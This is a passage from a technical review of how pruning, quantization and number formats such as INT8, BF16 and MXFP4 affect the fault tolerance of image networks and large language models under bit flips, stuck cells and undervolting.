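The team calculated the number of flips by multiplying the number of weights, the bits per weight and the BER. At a BER of 10⁻⁵, the original 8-bit network receives about 1,220 flips, and one with 70% of its weights removed receives about 370. For each BER, the team injected 500 random sets of flips and averaged the accuracy.

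With both pruning methods, the more heavily pruned networks were more accurate under faults. Gao and colleagues tested magnitude-based pruning with 6-bit, 8-bit, 12-bit and 16-bit weights, at BERs from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁴, and the order was the same at every width. They had found the same pattern in an earlier study with FP32 weights.

Reliability also improved clearly when weights went from 6 bits to 8. Beyond 8 bits, the original network and the most heavily pruned one gained little, while the lightly pruned ones continued to improve. Gao and colleagues suggest that a random flip is less likely to hit a significant bit in a wider number, but wider numbers also get more flips at the same bit error rate, which cancels that advantage. The 6-bit networks were about 2.5 points less accurate even without faults, which may have left them with less margin for error.

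Filter pruning helped less than magnitude-based pruning. When the team corrupted one layer at a time at a BER of 3 × 10⁻⁴, the eighth to thirteenth convolutional layers were generally the most vulnerable. Most of the weights that filter pruning removed came from these layers. Gao and colleagues explain that only important weights remained there, so each error was more likely to change an answer. These layers also hold most of the network's weights, so they received the most bit flips.

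The layers an engineer can most safely prune are also the ones where bit flips do the most damage. Pruning can help because a weight that matters little at its correct value can still do harm when a flip changes it.

This advantage depends on not storing the pruned weights. If an accelerator kept them in memory as zeros, the network with 70% of its weights pruned would still receive about 1,220 bit flips, and about 850 of those would turn a zero into a nonzero value.

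Bacellar and colleagues tried to account for the storage that sparse networks need by comparing networks of equal model size, with unstructured sparsity from 0% to 99%. Networks with at least 90% sparsity consistently outperformed dense ones. At equal size and BER, a sparse network should not receive fewer flips, so the result suggests that sparsity has some benefit beyond lower exposure. A possible reason, according to their theory, is that a neuron with fewer active inputs adds up fewer errors. However, their fault model flips bits in the parameters themselves. If the index data counted towards the size of the sparse networks but never suffered a flip, those networks had an unfair advantage.

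### Faults in an FPGA's configuration

Gao and colleagues also corrupted the configuration bits that define the FPGA's processing elements, the units that multiply and add. The design software marked 365,349 of these bits in each unit as essential. The team flipped the essential bits one at a time and compared the network's outputs with those of a fault-free run. When a flip changed the outputs, they measured the network's accuracy on 10,000 images. The experiment took about a month on 56 boards.

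About 115,000 of the essential bits, or just under a third, changed the network's outputs when flipped. Gao and colleagues call these critical bits, but over 70% of them left accuracy above 90%. Fewer than 14% of the critical bits, or about one in 23 of all essential bits, reduced accuracy below 15%.

Pruning hardly changed the number of critical bits or the share that ruined the network, because every version ran on the same circuit. Many of the most damaging faults were in the logic that controls the units or delivers their data, which a pruned network needs as much as an unpruned one. The two pruning methods did change the share of critical bits that left accuracy above 90%, one raising it and the other lowering it.

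With magnitude-based pruning, this harmless share fell as the pruning rate rose, dropping 3.4 percentage points for adder faults and 6 points for multiplier faults between 30% and 70% pruning. The accelerator still processed every zero, so the faulty circuit was used as often as before. But each sum had fewer non-zero products, so an error made up a larger part of the total. For example, if a faulty multiplier outputs 4 instead of 0, the error is a fifth of a correct sum of 20, but two-fifths if pruning has reduced that sum to 10.

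With filter pruning, about 76% of faults were harmless, a higher share than in the original network. The pruned layers had fewer filters, so they used the faulty circuit less often and produced fewer outputs for it to corrupt. Pruning more filters did not increase the benefit. As pruning rose from 20% to 80%, the share of harmless faults fell by one percentage point for the adders and barely changed for the multipliers. A faulty multiplier handled the same proportion of a layer's outputs however many filters the layer had. A faulty adder caused errors less often in the smaller network, but each error had a larger effect because there were fewer outputs to dilute it.

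These differences are only a few percentage points, much smaller than the reduction in weight flips. They still matter because the circuit has the same number of configuration bits whichever network it runs, so pruning doesn't reduce exposure here. Magnitude-based pruning therefore raises the failure rate, and filter pruning lowers it slightly. An engineer could get a larger benefit by shrinking the circuit. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues note that a pruned network can often reach the required speed on a smaller version of the accelerator, which has fewer configuration bits to corrupt.

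### A test that combines sensitivity and exposure

In *Exploring the Trade-Off Between Structured Pruning and Fault Tolerance*, Vinck, Jonckers and colleagues (2026) measured how sensitivity and exposure change together. They trained two image classifiers, ResNet-18 and the lighter MobileNetV2, to recognise types of land in satellite photographs. They pruned each network in ten steps, removing 14.9% of the remaining channels and retraining the network each time, until 20% of the original channels were left. They converted all the versions to 8-bit integers.

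Their simulator followed the data through one simple processing element. Before each inference, it chose a random bit from all the data that would pass through the element, including inputs, weights, biases, outputs and the 32-bit accumulator, and flipped it when the inference reached it. Each version of each network received 102,600 faults. The team recorded a silent data corruption (SDC) whenever the top-ranked class changed, even if the fault corrected a misclassification.

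In both networks, the SDC rate rose with more pruning, as expected from the redundancy argument. A growing share of the changes also turned correct answers into wrong ones. But the most heavily pruned versions needed less than 20% of the original operations, so they were exposed to faults for much less time per image.

To combine the two effects, Vinck and colleagues calculated a hypothetical FIT rate, the number of failures per billion hours. They imagined an accelerator that performs a billion multiply-accumulate operations per second and suffers one upset an hour when fully busy. It has to process ten images a second. If a network needs M operations per image and a fault changes its answer with probability s, the formula is:

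FIT = 10⁹ × (10M / 10⁹) × s

The fraction in brackets is the share of time the accelerator is busy. Suppose a network needs 50 million operations per image and keeps the accelerator busy half the time, so it is exposed to an average of 0.5 upsets an hour. If 1% of upsets change an answer, the failure rate is 0.005 an hour, or five million FIT. A pruned version that needs 10 million operations per image is exposed to 0.1 upsets an hour, so it reaches the same failure rate only if 5% of upsets change an answer.

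ResNet-18 was close to this break-even point. Its FIT rate stayed roughly stable during pruning, which implies that each fault became about five times as likely to change an answer. MobileNetV2's FIT rate fell slightly. Vinck and colleagues conclude that pruning can save energy and time without making the whole system much less reliable.

The slight fall for MobileNetV2 is weak evidence that pruning improves reliability. If 0.3% of injected faults changed an answer, 102,600 injections would produce about 300 changes, enough to estimate the rate to within about 11%. But the fall could come from random variation in training, which had a large effect in Pyne and colleagues' tests. The steady trend over ten pruning steps is more convincing than any single comparison, though the versions are not independent because each step started from the previous network.

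The choice of network mattered more than pruning. MobileNetV2's FIT rate was two to three times lower than ResNet-18's. Vinck and colleagues attribute this to MobileNetV2's design, which needs fewer operations than ResNet-18 but spreads information over about as many channels. A designer may therefore do better to start with an efficient network that has many channels than to prune an inefficient one.

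The stable FIT rate also depends on several assumptions about the hardware and its workload:

- **Error correction protects the main memory.** The simulator injected no faults there. In an unprotected memory, flipped weights would persist and accumulate between images, and exposure would depend on the number of stored bits instead of the number of operations.
- **The workload stays the same.** If an operator used the pruned ResNet-18's speed to process five times as many images, the accelerator would be as busy as before. It would fail about five times as often per hour, although the rate per image would stay the same.
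- **Faults do no harm while the accelerator is idle.** This suits temporary values in registers, which the next calculation overwrites. It doesn't suit stuck-at faults or errors in an FPGA's configuration, which are still there when work resumes.
- **Each fault flips one bit in a simple processing element.** The simulator left out control circuits and particles that flip several bits at once.

The assumed rate of one upset an hour matters much less, because a different rate would change every FIT value by the same factor and leave the comparison between pruned and unpruned networks unchanged.

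At that rate, hardware faults would cause far fewer errors than the networks make without them. Fewer than 0.3% of the injected faults turned a correct answer into a wrong one, so an accelerator in constant use would produce such an error less than once every 330 hours. The fault-free networks misclassified about 2–3% of images, or 720 to 1,080 an hour at ten images a second. Vinck and colleagues argue that errors caused by faults still matter for safety, because a fault can make a network misclassify with high confidence an image that it would normally classify easily.

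Pruning can also offset some of the time that protection takes. *Cost-Effective Fault Tolerance for CNNs Using Parameter Vulnerability Based Hardening and Pruning* (2024) reports that pruned networks with added protection ran up to 24% faster than unpruned networks with the same kind of protection.

### Cells stuck at one value

Pruning can also help with stuck cells, because the more zeros a network has, the more often a cell stuck at zero already holds the right value. Yuan, Liao and colleagues (2021), in *Improving DNN Fault Tolerance using Weight Pruning and Differential Crossbar Mapping*, studied this in resistive memory (ReRAM). A ReRAM cell stores a number as its electrical conductance, and a grid of cells can multiply and add without moving the weights to a separate processor. A stuck-off cell always has low conductance, which represents zero, while a stuck-on cell always has high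 conductance, which represents the largest value.

If P_off and P_on are the rates of the two faults and R is the share of weights that pruning sets to zero, the expected share of wrong weights is:

P_off(1 − R) + P_on

Pruning reduces only the first term. In simulations of ResNet18 on small colour photographs, with 1.6% of cells stuck off, the accuracy loss shrank as the pruning rate rose to 60%, then grew again because losing any of the few remaining weights did more damage. On ImageNet, a harder task, pruning 30% of the weights reduced the accuracy loss by up to two percentage points when 2.4% of cells were stuck off.

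Stuck-on faults limit this benefit. Yuan and colleagues cite measurements in which stuck-on faults were 5.2 times as common as stuck-off faults. If 1% of cells are faulty and the two types occur in that ratio, pruning 60% of the weights lowers the share of wrong weights only from 1% to about 0.9%.

The team therefore changed how the hardware represents zero. In their scheme, each weight is the difference between two cells, and a zero weight has both cells fully on. A stuck-on cell then does no harm to a pruned weight. A stuck-off cell now causes an error, but stuck-off cells are rarer. With 0.1% of cells faulty, the pruned network with the new scheme lost 0.2 percentage points of accuracy on the small photographs, compared with 1.2 points for an unpruned network with the usual scheme. The two networks differ in both pruning and representation, so the comparison doesn't show how much pruning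 alone contributed.

This use of pruning does not save much power either because, as Yuan and colleagues note, ReRAM accelerators cannot use the scattered zeros from unstructured pruning to reduce hardware or speed up calculations. Structured pruning would reduce the number of cells, but it would also remove the zeros that make stuck cells harmless.

Other studies of faults that set weights to zero have found little effect from pruning. Segee and Carter tested pruned networks in 1991. According to Ribes and colleagues, they used a small network with one input and one output, and imitated faults by zeroing weights. *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* (Dangarikar and Merkel, 2026) reports that pruning had no significant effect on the tolerance of Segee and Carter's network to the loss of a single weight. This is evidence against a strong form of the redundancy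 argument, but it comes from one very small network and a mild kind of fault.

In a larger test of their own, Dangarikar and Merkel trained a three-layer digit classifier partly on images altered to cause mistakes (adversarial training). They pruned up to 80% of its smallest weights, retrained it, and then set growing shares of the remaining weights to zero. The table shows accuracy on normal images with 40% of the remaining weights faulty, averaged over five runs.

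| Weights pruned | Average accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70.41% | 31.10 points |
| 20% | 80.89% | 13.83 points |
| 40% | 93.60% | 1.36 points |
| 60% | 89.10% | 7.02 points |
| 80% | 72.36% | 16.96 points |

Moderate pruning appears to help here, much as it did in Yuan and colleagues' simulations, but the results varied so much between runs that chance could explain the pattern. The unpruned and 40% pruned networks differ by 23 points, which is less than twice the standard error of that difference. Dangarikar and Merkel conclude that pruning had no clear or consistent effect. With 80% of the weights faulty, every version performed close to the level of guessing.

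Injecting faults only into the remaining weights was fair for stuck-at-zero faults, which would change nothing in a pruned weight, but it would not be fair for bit flips or stuck-on cells, which can turn a pruned zero into a large weight. The fault rates were also far higher than the 1.6–2.4% that Yuan and colleagues used for stuck-off cells, so the test provides little evidence about a device with only a few bad cells.

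### Faults in the index data

A network with unstructured pruning that doesn't store its zeros has to store the position of every remaining weight. Faults can also hit this index data, so counting only the weights underestimates the network's exposure. Suppose pruning removes 90% of a million 8-bit weights, and each remaining weight needs a 4-bit index. The network then occupies 1.2 million bits, 15% of its original size instead of 10%, and a third of those bits are index data.

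The effect of a bit flip in the index depends on the index's format. If the index stores each weight's absolute position, one flip moves one weight, and the network multiplies that weight by the wrong input. The weight stays within its normal range, which limits the damage. Other formats save space by storing the gap between one weight and the next. For example, weights at positions 3, 7 and 12 are stored as gaps of 3, 4 and 5. If a flip changes the 4 to a 5, the second weight moves to position 8 and the third to position 13. Every later weight in the same row also moves.

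There is little direct evidence on how much faults in position data matter. Ribes and colleagues flipped bits in indexes, but those indexes selected a weight's value from a shared table, not its position. The sizes they report for the quantized and pruned networks also match almost exactly the combined reductions from quantization and pruning, which leaves no room for position data. Gao and colleagues injected faults into weights and circuits.

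In the closest hardware evidence, Tyagi and colleagues found that Arm's Ethos-U55 was especially sensitive to soft errors in the units that direct data and decode weights. This suggests that an error in locating or unpacking weights can do more harm than an error in one weight, although the faults they studied were in circuits rather than in stored indexes.

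## Evidence from large language models

Most of the tests so far used image classifiers with tens of millions of weights or fewer, whereas large language models have billions. These models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and feed each token back in as input, so an early error can change everything that follows. Developers usually train them in BF16, a 16-bit format with eight exponent bits and seven mantissa bits, and often convert them to 8 or 4 bits for use. *Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death?*, which draws on over 500,000 evaluations, found that this conversion reduces accuracy only slightly when there are no faults. FP8 (8-bit floating point) lost no accuracy, well-tuned INT8 (8-bit integer) lost 1–3%, and 4-bit integer weights were competitive with INT8.

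### Random flips in 8-bit models

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Rotated Robustness*, flipped random bits in the weights of INT8 language models and measured the effect on perplexity. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. Their first test used OPT-125M, a small model with a normal perplexity of about 25, at a bit error rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, which corrupts about 200,000 of its bits. Over 500 runs, perplexity mostly stayed close to normal, but it rose above 100 in 26 runs (5.2%) and reached 6,442 in the worst.

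Liu and Chen then traced some of these collapses and found single bits that could reproduce them. One flip raised OPT-125M's perplexity from 25 to about 2,480. In Llama-2-7B, which has about seven billion weights, one flip raised it from 5 to about 21,800. If a single bit caused each of the 26 failures, about 180 of OPT-125M's 680 million weight bits can cause a collapse when flipped, and a random flip has about a one in four million chance of hitting one of them.

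The damage depends on the activations as well as the weights. Language models have a few channels with activations far larger than the rest. In one layer of OPT-125M, a single channel reached about 6 while its neighbors mostly stayed between −0.2 and 0.2. The layer multiplies each weight by an activation, so the same weight error does at least 30 times as much damage in that channel as in most of its neighbors. INT8 limits the weight error but not the activation that multiplies it, because these models kept their activations in 16 bits.

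Liu and Chen repeated the test 1,000 times on each of four larger models, with and without a defence that spreads out the large activations.

| Model | Average flips per run | Runs with perplexity above 100 | Worst perplexity | Worst perplexity with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.86 million | 0.2% | 226 | 15.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.3 million | 0.1% | 153 | 12.2 |
| Llama-2-7B | 15.5 million | 0.1% | 934 | 6.4 |
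| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.7 million | 3.4% | 32,500 | 8.4 |

The two largest models received almost the same number of flips, yet Qwen2.5-7B failed in 34 runs and Llama-2-7B in one. Size and number format alone can't explain that difference.

These results favour INT8 over 16-bit floating point, although Liu and Chen did not compare the two formats. At the same BER, an FP16 version of OPT-125M would have about 25,000 weights with a flipped top exponent bit, each 65,536 times too large. It would probably fail in every run, while the INT8 version survived about 95% of its runs.

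However, Liu and Chen injected faults only into the integer weights. Each output channel also has its own FP32 scale, and Llama-2-7B has about 1.4 million of these. At a BER of 3 × 10⁻⁴, about 400 of them would have a flipped top exponent bit, and each flip would make thousands of weights enormous. The low failure rates therefore apply only to a model with protected scales. Protecting the scales should add little overhead, because they take up less than 0.1% as much memory as the weights.

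### Spreading out large activations

The defence uses a rotation, a matrix Q that mixes channels without changing the overall size of the data. If X holds a layer's activations and W its weights, then:

XW = (XQ)(QᵀW)

The two sides are equal because QQᵀ is the identity matrix, so the layer computes the same result apart from rounding. But XQ has no single dominant channel. If the rotation spreads an activation of 6 evenly over 512 channels, each receives 6/√512, or about 0.27. The error from a bit flip in any one weight is then multiplied by only a small activation.

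The software can compute QᵀW in advance and quantize the result, so only the activations need extra computation while the model runs. On an Nvidia H200 GPU, the defence added 0.1–0.6% to storage, 5.2–14.1% to the time to process a prompt and 0.5–9.8% to the time to generate each token. Liu and Chen did not report how much extra energy it used.

With the defence, none of the four models exceeded a perplexity of 100 in 1,000 runs. For three of them this is weak evidence that the defence works, since the unprotected versions exceeded 100 only once or twice. The evidence is much stronger for Qwen2.5-7B, which exceeded 100 in 34 runs without the defence. The worst perplexity also fell sharply in every model.

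QuaRot, an earlier rotation method designed to make low-bit quantization more accurate, worked equally well against random bit flips. Some quantized language models may therefore already have this protection as a side effect of compression.

### Faults during inference

Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, built a fault injector, LLMFI, and tested Phi-3.5-mini, DeepSeek LLM 7B and Gemma 7B on 13 tasks covering multiple-choice reasoning, multilingual questions, mathematics and programming. Each trial flipped one bit of an FP16 value, either a stored weight or an activation. The flip occurred while the model was reading the prompt, producing its first token or generating the rest of its answer.

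Averaged over the three models, the largest loss of accuracy was about four percentage points on multiple-choice tasks and five on programming. Bit flips in activations did the most harm to multiple-choice answers when they occurred while the model was generating the first token, because that token is usually the answer. The last three or four blocks of layers were the most sensitive, because few layers remained after them to correct the error. Within the final block, faults did the most harm in the layer that compresses a long list of activations into a shorter one.

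Most of the damage comes from flips in the top exponent bit, a familiar weakness of floating point. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, Phi answered 84% correctly without faults. Flipping the top exponent bit of an activation while the model read the prompt reduced this to 62.79%, while flips at other positions left it at 80.46% or higher. If only the top exponent bit mattered, the average loss over all 16 bit positions would be 1.3 percentage points, close to the 1.29 measured for flips at random positions.

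Huang, Di and Li rank the formats, from most to least resilient, as quantized integers, FP16, FP32 and BF16. They give no scores for this ranking, so the size of the differences is unknown. They attribute BF16's last place to its large exponent field, but FP32 also has eight exponent bits. FP32 could have done better because of how faults were counted. A random flip hits the top exponent bit one time in 16 in BF16 and one time in 32 in FP32, so the same number of flips would hit that bit twice as often in BF16. At an equal bit error rate, it would be hit equally often in both formats.

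An older study, *MPGemmFI* (2023), did find BF16 about four times less resilient than FP16 and three times less resilient than TF32, averaged over five models. One of the five was BERT, an early language model, whose accuracy in BF16 fell from 81.6% to 78.6% after four bit flips. BF16 and TF32 both have eight exponent bits, so the size of the exponent field can't fully explain these results either.

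The LLMFI study gives figures for one use of integers. Huang, Di and Li converted the compressing layers in Phi to INT8, left the others in FP16, and injected faults into activations while the model generated the first token. ARC is a set of school science questions.

| Task | Version of Phi | Accuracy without faults | Accuracy with one fault per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | all FP16 | 85.20% | 81.76% |
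| ARC | partly INT8 | 84.39% | 83.01% |
| BoolQ | all FP16 | 84.00% | 79.35% |
| BoolQ | partly INT8 | 82.93% | 81.74% |

INT8 reduced the harm from a fault by more than half, but it also made the model slightly less accurate without faults. On these figures, the partly INT8 version gives more correct answers overall only if faults affect at least 39% of answers on ARC or 31% on BoolQ. Real faults are far rarer than that, so resilience alone would not justify the conversion, but an engineer who chooses INT8 to save power also gets the resilience.

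### Whether quantization amplifies each flip

Some researchers instead assume that quantization makes models more vulnerable to faults. In *BitFlipScope*, Karamat, Saif and Chamon (2025) present a method for locating the corrupted part of a language model. They tested it on an 8-bit version of LLaMA 3.2 3B because, with fewer bits per weight, "quantization amplifies the impact of bit-flip faults".

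They assumed this, citing three earlier works, and did not test a higher-precision version of the model. Flipping one bit lowered the model's accuracy on a broad knowledge test from 61% to 3.2%, but they had searched for critical bits to flip, so the result does not show what a random flip would do.

The claim is true for integers with the same range, where the average flip is about twice as large in INT8 as in INT16. The comparison with BF16 is more relevant, because developers usually convert language models from that format, and here the claim holds for most flips but not for the worst one. For a weight of 0.05, 14 of the 16 BF16 flips change the value by 0.1 or less. In an INT8 format covering −0.5 to 0.5, three of the eight flips change it by more than 0.1, but none by more than 0.5. The worst BF16 flip turns the weight into about 10³⁷.

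### Crashes and longer answers

Faults in a GPU's registers can crash language models as well as image networks. In *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran six models with 124 million to 3.2 billion parameters and flipped bits in the registers that GPU instructions use. On average, one flip caused a crash or changed the output in 21.7% of runs. Flips in the low-order bits almost never changed the output silently, but in most cases they still crashed 10–20% of runs.

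Over 90% of the crashes came from causes such as invalid memory addresses, invalid register numbers and faulty instruction operands. A quantized model still has to calculate addresses, so a narrower weight format would not eliminate these crashes, but it could reduce their number if the model finished sooner.

*Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Models* (Sun, Coalson and colleagues, 2025) found that random bit flips could leave overall accuracy high while significantly reducing the quality of generated text. Performance fell more on tasks that required more complex reasoning. Comparing formats only on multiple-choice questions could therefore miss much of the harm.

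Faults can also waste power by making a model generate more tokens. In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026) tested language models that act as agents, using software tools over several steps. In each faulty run, they flipped two bits in one random weight, because the error correction in modern GPUs can repair a single wrong bit. On a smart-home task, Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy fell only from 75.6% to 71.4%, but the model generated 51% more tokens.

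Across three sets of tasks, energy use increased by 38%. Almost all of the increase came from runs in which the model repeated one token until it reached its output limit. The agents never recovered from this repetition, though they recovered from up to a quarter of their malformed requests to tools. Because a flipped weight persists, one fault could keep raising energy use over many requests. Rubey and colleagues did not compare number formats.

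### Permanent faults during training

In *LLM-PRISM*, Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026) studied how number formats affect training on a GPU with a permanent defect. They simulated stuck-at faults in the circuit design of Nvidia's H100 and recorded over 6,000 patterns of wrong output. They then reproduced the patterns that escaped the chip's own error checks while training two small language models, GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium, on 16 real H100s. In each of the 7,664 runs, one GPU behaved as if it were faulty. The defect corrupted anything from one training step in a thousand to every step.

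Depending on the model and format, between 57% and 76% of runs ended with perplexity within 1% of normal, which is about as much as perplexity varies without faults. The table shows the results for GPT-2 Small.

| Format | Unaffected | Finished with a different perplexity | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 72.3% | 11.0% | 16.7% |
| BF16 | 66.8% | 6.3% | 26.9% |
| FP8 | 57.6% | 0.5% | 41.9% |

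The LLM-PRISM paper ranks FP8 as the most resilient format and FP16 as the least, because perplexity varied least among the FP8 runs that finished. Ranking the formats by the number of unaffected runs gives the reverse order. FP8 runs almost always either finished normally or crashed, while FP16 runs more often finished with a damaged model.

A crash may be preferable to silent damage because the operator knows something went wrong and can replace the faulty GPU and restart from the last saved copy, losing only the work since then. After silent damage, training may continue for weeks and produce a worse model, with no sign of which machine caused it. Some FP16 runs finished with a perplexity about 600% above normal when the researchers turned off a standard safeguard that skips a training step if its error measure becomes invalid. Such extreme cases were rarer with the safeguard on, but they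 still occurred.

A model could be damaged even when its perplexity was normal. Some GPT-2 Medium runs in BF16 recovered from brief disturbances or drifted slowly without any visible change in perplexity, but the finished models did worse on tests of reading and reasoning.

The paper attributes the extra crashes in BF16 and FP8 to a narrower range of values, which can't be right for BF16 because its range is much wider than that of FP16. BF16 may crash more because a flipped exponent bit can produce a far larger number than in FP16, causing later calculations to overflow. The crash rates depend on how often the researchers activated each defect, so they do not predict how often real training would fail. They also do not show how a finished model in INT8 or INT4 would respond to a fault.

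### Four-bit formats and missing comparisons

Newer GPUs support 4-bit block-scaled formats, in which each block of numbers shares a scale. *CertiSum* (2026) explains that Nvidia's Blackwell and AMD's MI350X GPUs can directly process one of these, MXFP4, which uses blocks of 32 and an 8-bit scale that is always a power of two. Each number is 0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4 or ±6, multiplied by the scale. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) reports that Nvidia's own format, NVFP4, uses blocks of 16 and an 8-bit floating-point scale, with a further FP32 scale for the whole tensor (the full array of numbers).

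The main danger is again a flip in a shared scale.

| Format | Bits per weight | Share of bits in block scales | Effect of flipping a scale's top exponent bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MXFP4 | 4.25 | 5.9% | usually makes 32 weights about 10³⁸ times larger |
| NVFP4 | 4.5 | 11.1% | makes 16 weights 256 times larger or smaller |

MXFP4 therefore shares BF16's worst weakness, the top exponent bit, but has fewer of these bits. BF16 has one for every weight, MXFP4 has one for every 32 weights, and the INT8 models that Liu and Chen tested have one for every few thousand, in the channel scales. By this count, MXFP4 should tolerate random flips better than BF16 but worse than INT8. NVFP4 has more scales than MXFP4, but a flip in one of them does far less damage. Zhang and colleagues' tests of a block floating-point accelerator also point to the shared exponent as the weak spot, but none of the measurements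 described here covers MXFP4 or NVFP4.

For 4-bit integers, too, the argument relies on calculations and tests of small image networks. *ReaLM* (2025) injected errors into the matrix products of two language models, but it used INT8 inputs. The evidence lacks a test of the same language model in BF16, INT8 and INT4, with faults in the scales as well as the weights, at both equal BER and equal numbers of bit flips. It also lacks a radiation-beam comparison of the same language model in different formats.

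This section has no results for ternary models, whose weights are all −1, 0 or +1. The closest evidence is the earlier test of BIT, which tolerated high error rates with one-bit weights and activations. BIT is much smaller than current language models, so the result may not apply to them.

Evidence on pruned language models is also missing. The nearest substitute is a mixture-of-experts model, which keeps all its weights in memory but uses only some of them for each token. Huang, Di and Li found that flipping one weight bit reduced accuracy on ARC about half as much in a mixture-of-experts version of Phi as in the ordinary version. But the mixture-of-experts version has 41.9 billion parameters and the ordinary one 3.8 billion, so at equal BER it would receive 11 times as many flips. Because pruning would reduce the number of stored weights, this result can't show whether a pruned language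 model would be safer.

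## Whether compression still saves power below the safe voltage

An operator can deliberately run a chip below its rated voltage to save power, accepting some errors in the hope that the network will tolerate them. Compressed networks tend to lose accuracy sooner as the voltage falls, but in published tests they still do more work per watt than uncompressed ones. Most of the power savings from undervolting come before the first error appears, so there is less to gain from lowering the voltage further.

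### Power, delay and errors

A chip's power consumption has two parts:

P = αCV²f + IV

A chip's power is αCV²f + VI. The first term is dynamic power, which the chip uses to switch its transistors. V is the supply voltage, f is the clock frequency, C is the circuit's capacitance and α is the share of that capacitance that switches in each cycle. The second term is static power, from a leakage current I that flows even when nothing switches. At the same clock speed, lowering the voltage by 20% cuts dynamic power by 36%, because 0.8² is 0.64.

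Lowering the voltage also causes timing errors, because transistors switch more slowly. Omidi, Tahmasivand and colleagues (2026), in *Faults That Fortify*, approximate the chance of such a fault as:

fault probability ≈ e^(−β(V − V_min))

Here V_min is the minimum stable voltage and β is a constant that depends on the hardware. Each further step down in voltage multiplies the number of faults by about the same factor, while the power saved per step barely changes.

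### The saving before errors appear

Salami, Onural and colleagues (2020) measured how much power they saved in each voltage range in *An Experimental Study of Reduced-Voltage Operation in Modern FPGAs*. They ran five image classifiers with 8-bit weights on three identical FPGA boards, using an accelerator called the DPU. At the rated 850 mV, the FPGA used an average of 12.59 W. Accuracy stayed the same down to an average of 570 mV, so the guardband was 280 mV, or a third of the rated voltage. Below that, accuracy fell faster and faster, and at about 540 mV the boards stopped responding.

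Removing the guardband raised the number of operations per watt by a factor of 2.6. Going down to 540 mV added 43%, for a total factor of 2.6 × 1.43 = 3.7. Slowing the clock by 40% avoided the errors at 540 mV but reduced the extra gain to 25%, for a total factor of 2.6 × 1.25 = 3.25.

| Voltage and clock | Operations per watt | Approximate power | Speed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 850 mV, full clock | 1 | 12.6 W | 100% | normal |
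| 570 mV, full clock | 2.6 | 4.8 W | 100% | normal |
| 540 mV, full clock | 3.7 | 3.4 W | 100% | close to guessing |
| 540 mV, slower clock | 3.25 | 2.7 W | 70% | normal |

Lowering the voltage by the first 280 mV saves about 7.8 W without causing errors. The last 30 mV, down to 540 mV, saves about 1.5 W more but causes errors. An operator could not use the full 1.5 W, because the networks' accuracy was close to chance at 540 mV. Stopping partway would preserve some accuracy but save less.

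With the slower clock, the chip uses 56% of the power it used at 570 mV and takes 43% longer, so each image needs about 20% less energy. This suits a device that doesn't need quick results, though its camera and other parts could use up the saving if they have to stay on for longer. When Salami and colleagues used a measure that also penalises slowness, the best setting was 570 mV at full speed.

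These gains are larger than expected if power scales with the square of the voltage. On that basis, going from 850 to 570 mV should raise operations per watt by a factor of 2.2, and a fall in leakage current may explain the rest. Going from 570 to 540 mV should add only about 11%, and it is unclear why the measured gain was 43%. On another chip, the gain in the range with errors might be even smaller.

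The safe minimum differed by 31 mV between the three boards, about the width of the range in which they ran but made errors. A voltage that causes no errors on one board could badly reduce accuracy on another, so an operator would have to test each chip. Temperature also affects accuracy, because circuits in this FPGA get faster as they warm up. Below 570 mV, the network was more accurate when the chip was warmer, but the tests only covered 34 to 52 °C. Manufacturers set the guardband for the worst conditions they expect, and a device that starts up in freezing weather may need part of it.

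Recent tests also found wide guardbands. The hardware in *VeSGA* (2026) classifies graphs using very long vectors instead of a neural network. At 0.65 V, it used half the dynamic energy and gave exactly the right results for all 7,538 graphs. At lower voltages, the arithmetic degraded gradually, but the control circuits failed abruptly. A neural network's tolerance for wrong numbers doesn't help if the control circuits hang.

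Omidi and colleagues lowered the voltage of an Nvidia RTX 3090 graphics card from 1.031 V to between 0.806 and 0.837 V without changing its clock speed. A trained network lost little accuracy. They report power savings of 34–39%, almost exactly what they would get by assuming that power is proportional to the square of the voltage, so they may have calculated the savings instead of measuring them.

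### Which bits undervolting corrupts

The graphics card produced errors, but they were mostly harmless. When the team repeated an FP32 multiplication a billion times, nearly all the flipped bits were in the mantissa and very few in the exponent. If the flips had been random, about one in 32 would have hit the dangerous top exponent bit.

Integer circuits may behave in the opposite way. When an adder sums two integers, a carry may have to pass through every lower position before it reaches the top bit, so the top bits are often the last to settle. Fornt, Fontova-Musté and colleagues (*GAVINA*, 2025) found in circuit simulations that these bits were much more likely to be wrong at low voltage. Integers withstand random memory flips better than floating point, but that ranking may not hold for undervolted arithmetic. Neither study compared the two formats on the same chip.

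### Quantized and pruned networks at low voltage

Salami and colleagues tested compression on VGGNet, here a six-layer network that sorts small colour photographs into ten classes. They quantized it to every width from 8 bits down to 4. The narrower versions lost more accuracy at low voltage but performed more operations per watt. A pruned version also lost more accuracy than the unpruned one, and it crashed at 555 mV instead of 540 mV. It was still more power-efficient because it performed fewer operations.

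The higher crash voltage has little effect on power. Dynamic power is about 6% higher at 555 mV than at 540 mV, so pruning only has to remove about one operation in twenty to make up for it. Eliminating the guardband saves far more power, a factor of 2.6. Salami and colleagues found that this saving did not depend on the application, so a compressed network should get it in addition to its own saving. If pruning halves the number of operations, for example, each image would need about a fifth of the original energy, with no errors from the lower voltage.

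This evidence comes from one small network. The team reports similar results for the other four networks but gives figures only for VGGNet.

Among the uncompressed networks, ResNet50 and Inception were relatively sensitive to undervolting, which Salami and colleagues link to their large number of parameters. The pruning result is hard to reconcile with that explanation, because the pruned network had fewer parameters but was more sensitive. The difficulty of the task may matter more. ResNet50 and Inception had to choose between 1,000 classes. AlexNet has more than twice as many parameters as either, but it only had to tell cats from dogs, and Salami and colleagues do not identify it as sensitive.

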